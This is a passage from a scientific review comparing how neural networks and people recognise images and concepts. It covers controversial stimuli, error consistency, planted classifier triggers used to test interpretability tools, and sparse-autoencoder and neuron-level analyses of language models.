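With machines, the answer format often limits what a test can show. Many networks label a teapot with the texture of a golf ball "golf ball", while people say "teapot". Firestone compares this to two people looking at Michelangelo's *David*, where one says "man" and the other says "marble". Each might have given the other's answer as a second choice, so a test that accepts only one label can exaggerate the difference. A network may also have no correct label to choose, as when AlexNet was shown fooling images.

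Limits on resolution can also make people and networks seem to process images more differently than they do. Some adversarial changes are too small for a screen or the human eye to reproduce, so people's immunity to them may be weak evidence about how the mind processes images. Firestone describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, who searched for changes that would fool networks viewing images through a simulated retina. When they altered an image of a cat so that these networks classified it as a dog, the cat gained visibly dog-like features, and people who saw the image briefly also called it a dog.

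The distinction could be used to excuse any failure, so it is useful only when someone names a specific obstacle and tests what happens without it. Some differences remain even when people and networks choose between the same two answers. Nine CNNs performed at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best CNN was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone considers this a real difference, but only for those networks. Funke and colleagues later argued that feedback connections, which those CNNs lacked, might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks.

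The same issue arises with newer systems. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that extra task demands can hide a language model's abilities.

### Images made to divide the models

If several rules fit the existing results, the most useful new probe is one on which they disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, search for such images automatically. They take two networks, $A$ and $B$, and two classes, such as 3 and 7, and look for an image that $A$ labels only "3" and $B$ labels only "7". With $p_A(3)$ for the probability that $A$ gives to the presence of a 3, and so on, the score of an image is

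$$c = \min\{p_A(3),\; 1-p_A(7),\; p_B(7),\; 1-p_B(3)\}.$$

If $A$ gives 0.95 for 3 and 0.10 for 7, and $B$ gives 0.90 for 7 and 0.20 for 3, the four terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, and the score is the smallest of these, 0.80. The search starts from noise, changes the pixels to raise the score, and succeeds if the score reaches 0.75. People then judge the image. Since the two networks give incompatible answers, at least one of them must differ from people.

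Ordinary images can fail to reveal which features a network uses. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that separates pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. This network could be more accurate than one that uses the animals' features, yet classify less like a person does.

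One study compared nine models trained on handwritten digits. It used 100 ordinary images and 720 "controversial" ones, each generated so that two models would classify it as different digits. Thirty people rated how probable it was that each digit was present in an image, and could answer that none was. When both models were ordinary classifiers, people usually saw no digit in the controversial image, which was evidence against both models. A model called Analysis by Synthesis predicted people's ratings best overall. It learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that makes a new image most probable.

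A second experiment used seven models trained on small colour photographs. Sixty people took part, and each of two groups saw different controversial images. The best model was a hybrid that learned both to label images and to estimate how probable they were. These results support Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that fooling images work on networks that never learn which images are probable.

However, the rankings depend on the choice of images. Controversial images made up 88% of the digit test. On the ordinary digits, standard classifiers predicted people's ratings better than Analysis by Synthesis did. In both experiments, the average of other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did, so even the best models differed from human vision. The method also compares only the models that researchers include, so someone who suspects that a network uses a particular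 feature would need to build a model that uses it.

### Failing on the same images

Researchers can also compare systems by their mistakes. If two systems use the same strategy, they should get the same images wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measures this with error consistency, a score that corrects for the agreement two accurate systems would show by chance.

Suppose systems $i$ and $j$ are right on shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the images. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share

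$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share on which this actually happens, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

This kappa has the same form as the one Kim and colleagues used to measure people's agreement about textures. In a test with 160 silhouettes, people averaged 75% correct and CNNs 54%. For a person and a network with those scores, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.75 \times 0.54 + 0.25 \times 0.46 = 0.52$. If both were right or both wrong on 96 of the 160 images, $c_{\text{obs}}$ would be 0.60 and $\kappa$ would be $0.08/0.48$, or 0.17.

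On cue-conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues found an average consistency of 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, also scored 0.07 with people. Its consistency with ResNet-50 was 0.71, so it behaved much more like an ordinary CNN than like a person.

Unequal accuracy limits how high $\kappa$ can go, because $c_{\text{obs}}$ cannot exceed $1-|p_i-p_j|$. In the silhouette example, the maximum is 0.56. If a person named the shape in 80% of cue-conflict images and a network did so in 15%, $\kappa$ could not exceed 0.08, even if the network succeeded only where the person did. The low scores on those images may therefore partly result from the networks' preference for texture. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on ordinary photographs, where people and CNNs were about equally accurate,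 the more accurate CNNs were less consistent with people.

The measure also counts two wrong answers as agreement even if one system's answer is "dog" and the other's is "chair". Geirhos and colleagues describe consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy, because different procedures can give identical outputs.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

Many researchers rank networks by how well they predict human behaviour or brain activity. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues object that these rankings don't test any hypothesis about which features a network uses. A digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, although the two have different mechanisms.

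Critics have targeted Brain-Score, a benchmark that combines several studies of brains and behaviour. Some of these studies varied the images systematically, for example by comparing photographs with line drawings to find out how much shape matters. Brain-Score averages the results across such conditions, so we cannot tell from a network's score whether the network uses shape or texture.

The critique also has experimental support. Dujmović and colleagues added small patches of pixels to photographs so that a network could learn the categories from the patches alone. They compared the network's pattern of similarities between images with the pattern in macaque inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. With the patches in certain places, the two patterns matched as well as they did for networks trained on ordinary photographs, and moving the patches made the match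 better or worse. Gupta and Dobs used the same kind of comparison for illusory faces, so their correlations with brain recordings can't by themselves show that networks and people use the same features.

The rankings can also change from one test to another. One network scored 0.783 on one Brain-Score test of the first visual area of the cortex, which put it in the top ten, but 0.245 on another test of the same area, which put it outside the top 110.

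The article appeared with many replies. In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann and colleagues (2023) concede that networks fail many psychological tests, but argue that today's limitations often disappear and that some networks now have a shape bias similar to people's. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) report instead that networks' strategies diverge further from people's as the networks become larger and more accurate. Both could be right, since a network can develop a strong shape bias without making much use of the overall arrangement of an object's parts.

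Other replies defend the general approach. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, want to keep deep learning but test it on tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing actions. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argue that flexible networks give psychology a common framework that can still accommodate individual findings. Bowers and colleagues respond in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023) that everyone agrees networks will have an important role, but that researchers still disagree about how to measure the networks' similarity to people.

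Even if all these replies are correct, a network can still predict well by using the wrong features. Controlled experiments are better at exposing this because they change one feature at a time, but they can miss a feature that nobody thought to vary.

### Tests with a known answer

A method for finding unintended features is hard to evaluate when nobody knows which features a network uses. Borji and Lin avoided this problem by planting a small x in their digit images. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did the same on a larger scale, planting 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each trigger makes the network give an unrelated label.

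- **Patches.** A smiley emoji anywhere in an image produced the label "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.
- **Styles.** Repainting an image in the style of elephant skin always produced "ice cream".
- **Natural features.** A real fork in a photograph produced "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

For each patch or style, they altered only one in 3,000 training images. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by just 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the triggers.

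They then tested nine tools that create images to provoke a chosen label. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people did the same with the images from all nine tools. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool enabled people to choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none helped them identify the style triggers. Sixteen other tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influence the label, had the advantage of being given images that already contained a trigger, but most still struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector.

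*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition held the following year, in which one team beat the previous best average of 49%. Contestants also had to identify four secret natural triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and two of the five entries found all four. One of these was *TextCAVs* (2024), which measures how sensitive a network is to concepts described in words. Across the two studies, several methods helped people identify the patches and natural features, but the styles remained hard to identify.

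Both entries that found every secret trigger used methods that can compare the altered network with an ordinary one. The comparison makes a planted feature stand out, but no clean copy exists when a network learned a shortcut from its normal training data. Casper and colleagues also warn that planted triggers may be much easier to find than real faults, because networks tend to learn them unusually strongly.

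In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automated the search using only a network's responses to images. A language model proposes a feature that the network may rely on, creates images with and without it, and revises its hypothesis if the network's scores don't fit. They tested the method on 130 models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from a beach. Its explanations predicted the models' scores better than explanations from methods without the revision step.

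The agent also found plausible shortcuts in real networks. CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

Ten further models each depended on two features. When a model required both, such as a wooden bench and a beach, the agent found both in four cases out of five. When either feature was enough, it found both in only one out of five, probably because it stopped after finding one. A single minimal stimulus likewise misses cues that could substitute for the one it contains. The agent was also less successful with associations that are rare in real life, such as an apron detector's preference for aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors limit the hypotheses it generates.

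## Looking inside the network for the same concept

When either of two cues is enough for a network to assign a label, testing its outputs tends to reveal only one of them. A researcher with access to the network's internal activity can look for each cue separately. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's output by identifying the internal features and computations that cause it.

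### Three ways to find a feature

The most direct method is to study one unit, or neuron, at a time. Researchers run many inputs through the network, collect the ones that activate the unit most strongly, and look for what these have in common. If they all show eyes, the researchers may call the unit an "eye unit".

A linear probe starts from the concept instead. A researcher labels inputs according to whether they show an eye and records the activity $h$ that each one produces in some layer, as a list with one number per unit. A simple classifier then learns weights $v$ and a threshold $b$ so that it answers "eye" when

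$$v \cdot h > b.$$

A probe can find a concept that is spread over many units, but only a concept that somebody thought to label.

A network may also represent more features than it has units. Suppose two units carry three features, represented by the arrows $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is present, with strength 2, the activity of the two units is $(-1, 1.73)$. Neither unit represents a single feature, but the dot products of this activity with the three arrows are $-1$, $2$ and $-1$, so keeping only the largest recovers the right feature at the right strength. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the dot products are $0.5$, $0.5$ and $-1$, and keeping only the largest no longer recovers the features. Packing features together like this, which researchers call superposition, works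 best when few features are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such arrows without any labels. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, use a common version:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Here $z$ is a long list of feature strengths, and TopK sets all but the $k$ largest to zero. Training adjusts the weights and $b$ to bring the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close as possible to the original activity $h$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the arrow for one feature. The autoencoder is trained without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

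### Two tests of a claim about a feature

Calling a feature an "eye" feature means claiming that it responds only to eyes and that the network uses it, so that changing the feature changes the output. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also requires evidence that the same representation is used in different contexts.

Testing a feature for selectivity resembles a behavioural probe, except that the experimenter records the feature's activation instead of the network's answer. False alarms matter here too, since an "eye" feature may respond to anything round.

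To test for an effect, researchers change the feature while the network is running. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, do this with the update

$$h \leftarrow h + (z' - z)\,d,$$

where $z$ is the feature's current strength, $z'$ is the strength they want and $d$ is the feature's arrow. Setting $z'$ to zero removes the feature, and setting it higher or lower to influence the output is known as steering. A feature can pass the first test and fail the second, as layout did when Lovering and Pavlick tried to erase it.

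Kim and colleagues applied both ideas to shortcuts in a vision transformer. They took seven ImageNet categories with known shortcuts and used a single image from each to trace which features led to the label. For "freight car", the contributing features responded to containers, wheels and graffiti. They then removed the misleading feature from each category. The network became better at distinguishing pictures of the real object from pictures that showed only the misleading cue (the area under the curve rose from 0.854 to 0.904), while its accuracy on ordinary images barely changed (from 84.9% to 84.8%). An existing method that analyses the whole training set reached 0.917, so removing the features gave about four fifths of that method's improvement, although the researchers knew in advance which categories had a problem.

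### An "eye" in prose, keyboard art and drawing code

A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2025), a set of short reports, looked for the same concept in very different inputs. It covered versions of the company's Claude language models from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Sonnet 4.5. The inputs were all text, including ASCII art, which builds pictures from keyboard characters, and SVG code, which lists the shapes in a drawing with their positions, sizes and colours.

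The researchers had Claude produce smiley faces in ASCII and SVG and deleted any comments that described the picture or named its parts. They used sparse autoencoders, trained on a middle layer, to see which features were active at each point in the text. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to the eyes in both kinds of face and to descriptions of eyes in several languages.

This response depended on context. An @ sign alone did not activate the feature, but an @ sign below the first two lines of a head did. In SVG code, a small circle counted as an eye only after a larger circle had established the outline of a face. When the researchers moved the eyes above everything else in the text, the response disappeared, however much of the face came afterwards. A language model of this kind reads from beginning to end, so its activity at the eyes cannot depend on a face that comes later. (Moving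 the eyes can also change the SVG picture, because later shapes cover earlier ones and a filled face would hide them.)

Anthropic also examined how Sonnet 4.5, before it was trained to be an assistant, processed a drawing of a dog written as code. Features for eyes, nose and mouth responded to the corresponding lines of code and to the ASCII face. But the "eye" feature also responded to the dog's ears and nose. When the researchers rearranged the four circles that made up the eyes, only the one they moved to the top of the code produced a weaker response.

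The "mouth" feature responded most to one of the curves in the dog's mouth. It also responded slightly at the start of the tail, also a curve, but stopped as soon as the code gave the tail's actual shape. The researchers then moved the mouth and tail curves away from the eyes, some to the top of the code and some to the bottom. After this change, the feature responded most to the dog's collar, a red rectangle with rounded corners. The response stayed high throughout the collar's code and continued into the bell.

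Anthropic calls these responses a language-model version of face pareidolia. The comparison partly fits, because a feature for a facial part responds to something that is not that part. But a person who sees a face in a socket is looking at the whole socket, whereas the model reaches the collar before it has read the rest of the drawing. After two eyes, a mouth is reasonable to expect. The response may therefore be more like the answers vision-language models give about five-legged dogs, which are based on expectation.

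Anthropic asks whether the collar activates the feature because it is red and rounded or because it is close to the eyes, but does not answer the question. One could test this by putting a blue square next to the eyes in some drawings and a red rounded rectangle far from them in others. A drawing with the collar but no eyes would show whether the feature can activate without a face.

The features also activated on drawings that Claude had not made. In the code for a dog drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes. It didn't activate a nose feature until the researchers moved it after the eyes. A drawing of a pelican on a bicycle activated features for wheels, feet, eyes and a mouth, and its wings activated a feature for soft or fluffy textures.

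### Turning a smile into a frown

To test whether features could also affect a drawing, Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 the code for a yellow smiley and asked for a simple drawing in a similar style. Without steering, the model copied the face with a slightly lower smile. The researchers then steered features they had found using ordinary sentences about smiles, cats and other things. Steering a "smile" feature negatively produced a frown, and weaker negative steering produced a straight mouth. The same feature turned the ASCII smile into a frown. A "cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and a "wrinkles" feature added wrinkles.

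These results are good evidence that some features link written concepts to drawings, because the researchers selected the features using prose and saw the effects in code. But they are not evidence that the model uses the collar as a mouth. The features that steered best were ones that make the model more likely to produce a word such as "smile". Features that respond to a concept in the input, like the "eye" and "mouth" features, steered less well. The "mouth" feature wrongly responded to the collar, but Anthropic did not report changing it there and checking the output, which is the other half of the usual test. A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour.

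Steering can also push a feature to strengths that never occur naturally, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs applies inside the network too.

Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like those of a colleague sharing "preliminary experiments for a few minutes at a lab meeting". The study consists mostly of single examples and does not report hit or false-alarm rates. It describes the "eye" feature as sensitive to the colour of circles in one passage and resilient to changes of colour in another. It does not explore how the model gets from lines of code to an "eye" feature.

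Even so, the study found an illusion without asking the model anything, so the "mouth" response to the collar can't come from a default answer or the wording of a question, as some answers about illusory faces did. The response might also never affect the model's answers, in which case a behavioural test would miss it.

### An illusion built from a mechanism

Researchers can also use what they know about a computation to design a misleading input. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and the task of breaking lines in text of a fixed width. People can see when a line is nearly full. A language model receives only a sequence of tokens, with no character counts, so it has to work out the following:

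1. How many characters the current line already contains.
2. How wide the lines are, judging by the earlier ones.
3. How much room is left, and whether the next word fits.

In the main example, each line could hold 50 characters and the current line had 42, which left room for eight. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten with its space and full stop, so the model correctly predicted a line break, with a probability of 0.79.

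Gurnee and colleagues found features for each quantity. Ten features tracked the number of characters so far in the line, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55. To test whether the model used this count, they replaced the internal activity for 42 characters with the average activity for other counts, and the model's line-breaking changed accordingly. Removing the part of the activity that carried the count had a large effect only where a line break came next.

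The model makes these comparisons with attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of the heads involved in counting look back from one line break to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that in files that record changes to code, these heads looked back to the symbol @@ instead, which marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count.

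This suggested that @@ could create an illusion in ordinary prose. The heads might treat it as a new starting point, so the model would underestimate the line's length and predict that the next word would fit. Gurnee and colleagues inserted @@ into the example without changing the line's length. The heads attended to it, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

To test whether any odd symbol would disrupt the prediction, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters in the same positions. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break, but a line break remained the top prediction. The few that disrupted it substantially were mostly related to code, such as two closing braces. The more a pair shifted the counting heads' attention, the more it tended to affect the prediction, as the proposed mechanism implies.

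The illusion also worked when the model was asked directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. When the part after @@ was longer than the other piece, the model chose the other piece as shorter, as expected if it measures length from the @@.

A purely behavioural search could also have found the effect, since there are only about 9,000 pairs of ordinary keyboard characters and a computer could try them all. But someone would first have had to think of inserting pairs of characters into prose, and the search would not have explained why @@ works. Knowing the mechanism gave the researchers both a hypothesis and a stimulus to test it with. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this effect and human visual illusions can both come from applying a learned expectation in the wrong place, though they do not claim a direct analogy.

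### Names that researchers read into features

Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most. Yang and colleagues, for example, look for what the strongest examples of each feature share, then rely on human experts to combine the features into an explanation. Researchers can learn little from these examples about the feature's weaker responses, or about cases where the concept is present but the feature is inactive.

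Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, but reading examples did not show them how the features differed. The differences became clear only when they ran behavioural probes, testing the features on artificial text with controlled line widths.

A better check on a name is whether it predicts new responses. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a language model, then gave the descriptions to another model, which could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That comparison is fairly easy, because a description such as "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from random text even if the neuron responded only to Colorado.

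Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to simulate neurons word by word. Replacing a removed neuron with its simulated activity repaired 73% of the repairable damage, at least where the neuron was highly active. This is stronger evidence because the description has to be accurate in detail. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that such results depend on the set of prompts used, while a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in new situations.

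A good summary score for a sparse autoencoder feature also does not guarantee that the feature reflects anything the network learned. Even an autoencoder fitted to a network with random, untrained weights can produce features that score well.

### Pictures of a unit can show the wrong thing

Activation maximisation, which produced some of the fooling images, can also generate a picture that strongly activates a single internal unit. Researchers have often used such pictures to decide what a unit detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that the picture can be completely unrelated to how the unit responds to ordinary images.

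They built a unit that responded to feathers in photographs but whose picture showed a doughnut. Let $F$ be the activity of a feather unit and $D$ that of a doughnut unit. A small classifier outputs $E = 1$ for a photograph and $E = 0$ for an image produced by activation maximisation. With a large constant $k$, and $\text{ReLU}$ replacing negative values with zero, the new unit can be written as

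$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big).$$

For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A = F$. During activation maximisation, the second term is zero and $A = D$, so the search produces a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues modified a whole layer of an image classifier in this way, and could make the search produce pictures of the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, going from 69.1% to 68.7%.

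Few networks contain a trick like this, so they also checked an unmodified one, Inception-V1. If a picture made for the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats. They scaled the similarity between activations so that 1 was the level for photographs of the same category and 0 the level for photographs of different categories. The pictures scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their activations started to resemble those of the right photographs only in the last third. This test covered one network and pictures for its final layer, so it doesn't show that every such picture is misleading.

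Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs a unit responds to most and least does not determine its response to any other input. The same picture could come from a unit that responds only to that image or from one that responds almost as strongly to every other image. This is the underdetermination described in the previous section, with a single extreme input as the evidence. The proof limits what researchers can guarantee, but real units may behave better than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with real examples.

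### Probes that fail on unfamiliar positions

A probe can also learn a shortcut of its own. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested this possibility with a network that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes to detect six strategic concepts, such as an outpost (a knight on a secure advanced square), in the network's internal activity. They tested the probes on Chess960, which keeps the same rules of strategy but shuffles the back row, making memorised openings useless. Expert players had labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept.

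The table gives the percentage of positions that one type of linear probe classified correctly.

| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
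| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

The probes did worse on Chess960 for every concept. Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10% to 20%, but their full results for three types of probe show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging 7.6. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract concepts.

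The results could also mean that the network represents outposts in the same way in both games, but the probe learned to detect something that accompanies outposts in standard chess. The last column should help distinguish between the two explanations, since probes trained on Chess960 could not have learned associations specific to standard positions. These probes did poorly too, which suggests that the concepts are harder to read in Chess960. But they were trained on only 240 positions, which would also lower their accuracy. The network's play supports Lomasov and colleagues' explanation, because its strength falls towards amateur level in Chess960.

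The probes also became less accurate in deeper layers, dropping from about 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift from human concepts to "alien" ones, but the deeper layers might hold the human concepts in a form that these probes could not read. They also did not test whether altering the detected directions changed the network's moves, so even the accurate early probes show only that the information was available.

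Gurnee and colleagues give an example of a probe that was accurate but misleading. Inside the model they studied, the number of characters in a line is represented along a twisting curve in about six dimensions. A linear probe still predicted this count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), which wrongly suggested that the representation was a straight line. The curve is like a spiral staircase, where height alone gives the step number but leaves out the direction a climber is facing. The model depends on the part of the curve that the probe misses, because its attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve to line up with the other.

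### The dispute over single neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed impossible to understand. One neuron in Inception-V1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took such mixtures as evidence of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence.

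Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. An automated project from 2023 had counted only about 1.7% of the neurons in an earlier model as interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and network designs. In a retrained version of Inception-V1 with modern improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

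On this account, many apparent mixtures arise because a neuron gradually starts responding to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the end result would think the neuron detected two unrelated things. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak responses one includes and what one counts as a single thing.

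*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, published by Anthropic in November 2026) examines what a neuron does to the rest of the model as well as what activates it. A neuron with activity $a$ adds $a\,w$ to the model's running total, where $w$ is a fixed list of numbers, so unrelated inputs can have the same effect. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the Gospel of John and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, and it adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description of the neuron's inputs had missed this connection.

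In Shone and Dunlap's samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. This measures how often one response carries two concepts, not how many functions a neuron has overall, so it doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%. Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after they change many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. They interpreted the neurons' contributions with a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which shows the concepts a model is ready to put into words. The technique may be less informative about neurons whose effects are hard to describe in words.

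Neurons have also done well in practical tests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering models, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

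In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted the neurons a model needs for each token. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity they studied in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Using the same limit on error, inneratom-ai tested 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody could read that many for each token, even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

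Results from image models seem to point the other way. In blind ratings, Kim and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features easier to interpret than raw neurons in every layer of a vision transformer, and so did 16 people from outside the field. But these "neurons" appear to be single positions in the running total that all layers share, not the units that add to it. Linsefors expects superposition in the running total but not in the units, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026). If that is right, both sets of results could be correct. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

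The dispute affects where researchers should look for an "eye" or "mouth" feature, but neurons and autoencoder features have to pass the same tests of selectivity and effect. Anthropic's interpretability team no longer mainly aims to explain whole networks piece by piece. It now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

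### Behavioural and internal evidence compared

Finding a feature and changing it are separate kinds of internal evidence, so the table lists them separately.

| | Behavioural probes | Finding an internal feature | Changing an internal feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | Inputs and outputs only | Internal activity as well | The ability to alter that activity during a run |
| **What it can rule out** | Rules that predict different answers to the probes | The hypothesis that the network holds no readable information about the concept | The hypothesis that the feature has no effect on the output for the inputs tested |
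| **Typical error** | Mistaking a response bias, or a side effect of the stimulus, for the concept | Naming a feature after a few strong examples, or training a probe that learns a shortcut | Pushing the network into a state that never occurs naturally, or missing a backup cue that hides the feature's effect |
| **Cost** | Low for each answer, but some methods need up to a million answers, and people often have to judge the stimuli | High at first: training an autoencoder, then expert time to interpret it (Kim and colleagues annotated about 6,600 features by hand) | Low for each change once somebody has found the feature, but every feature and context needs its own test |
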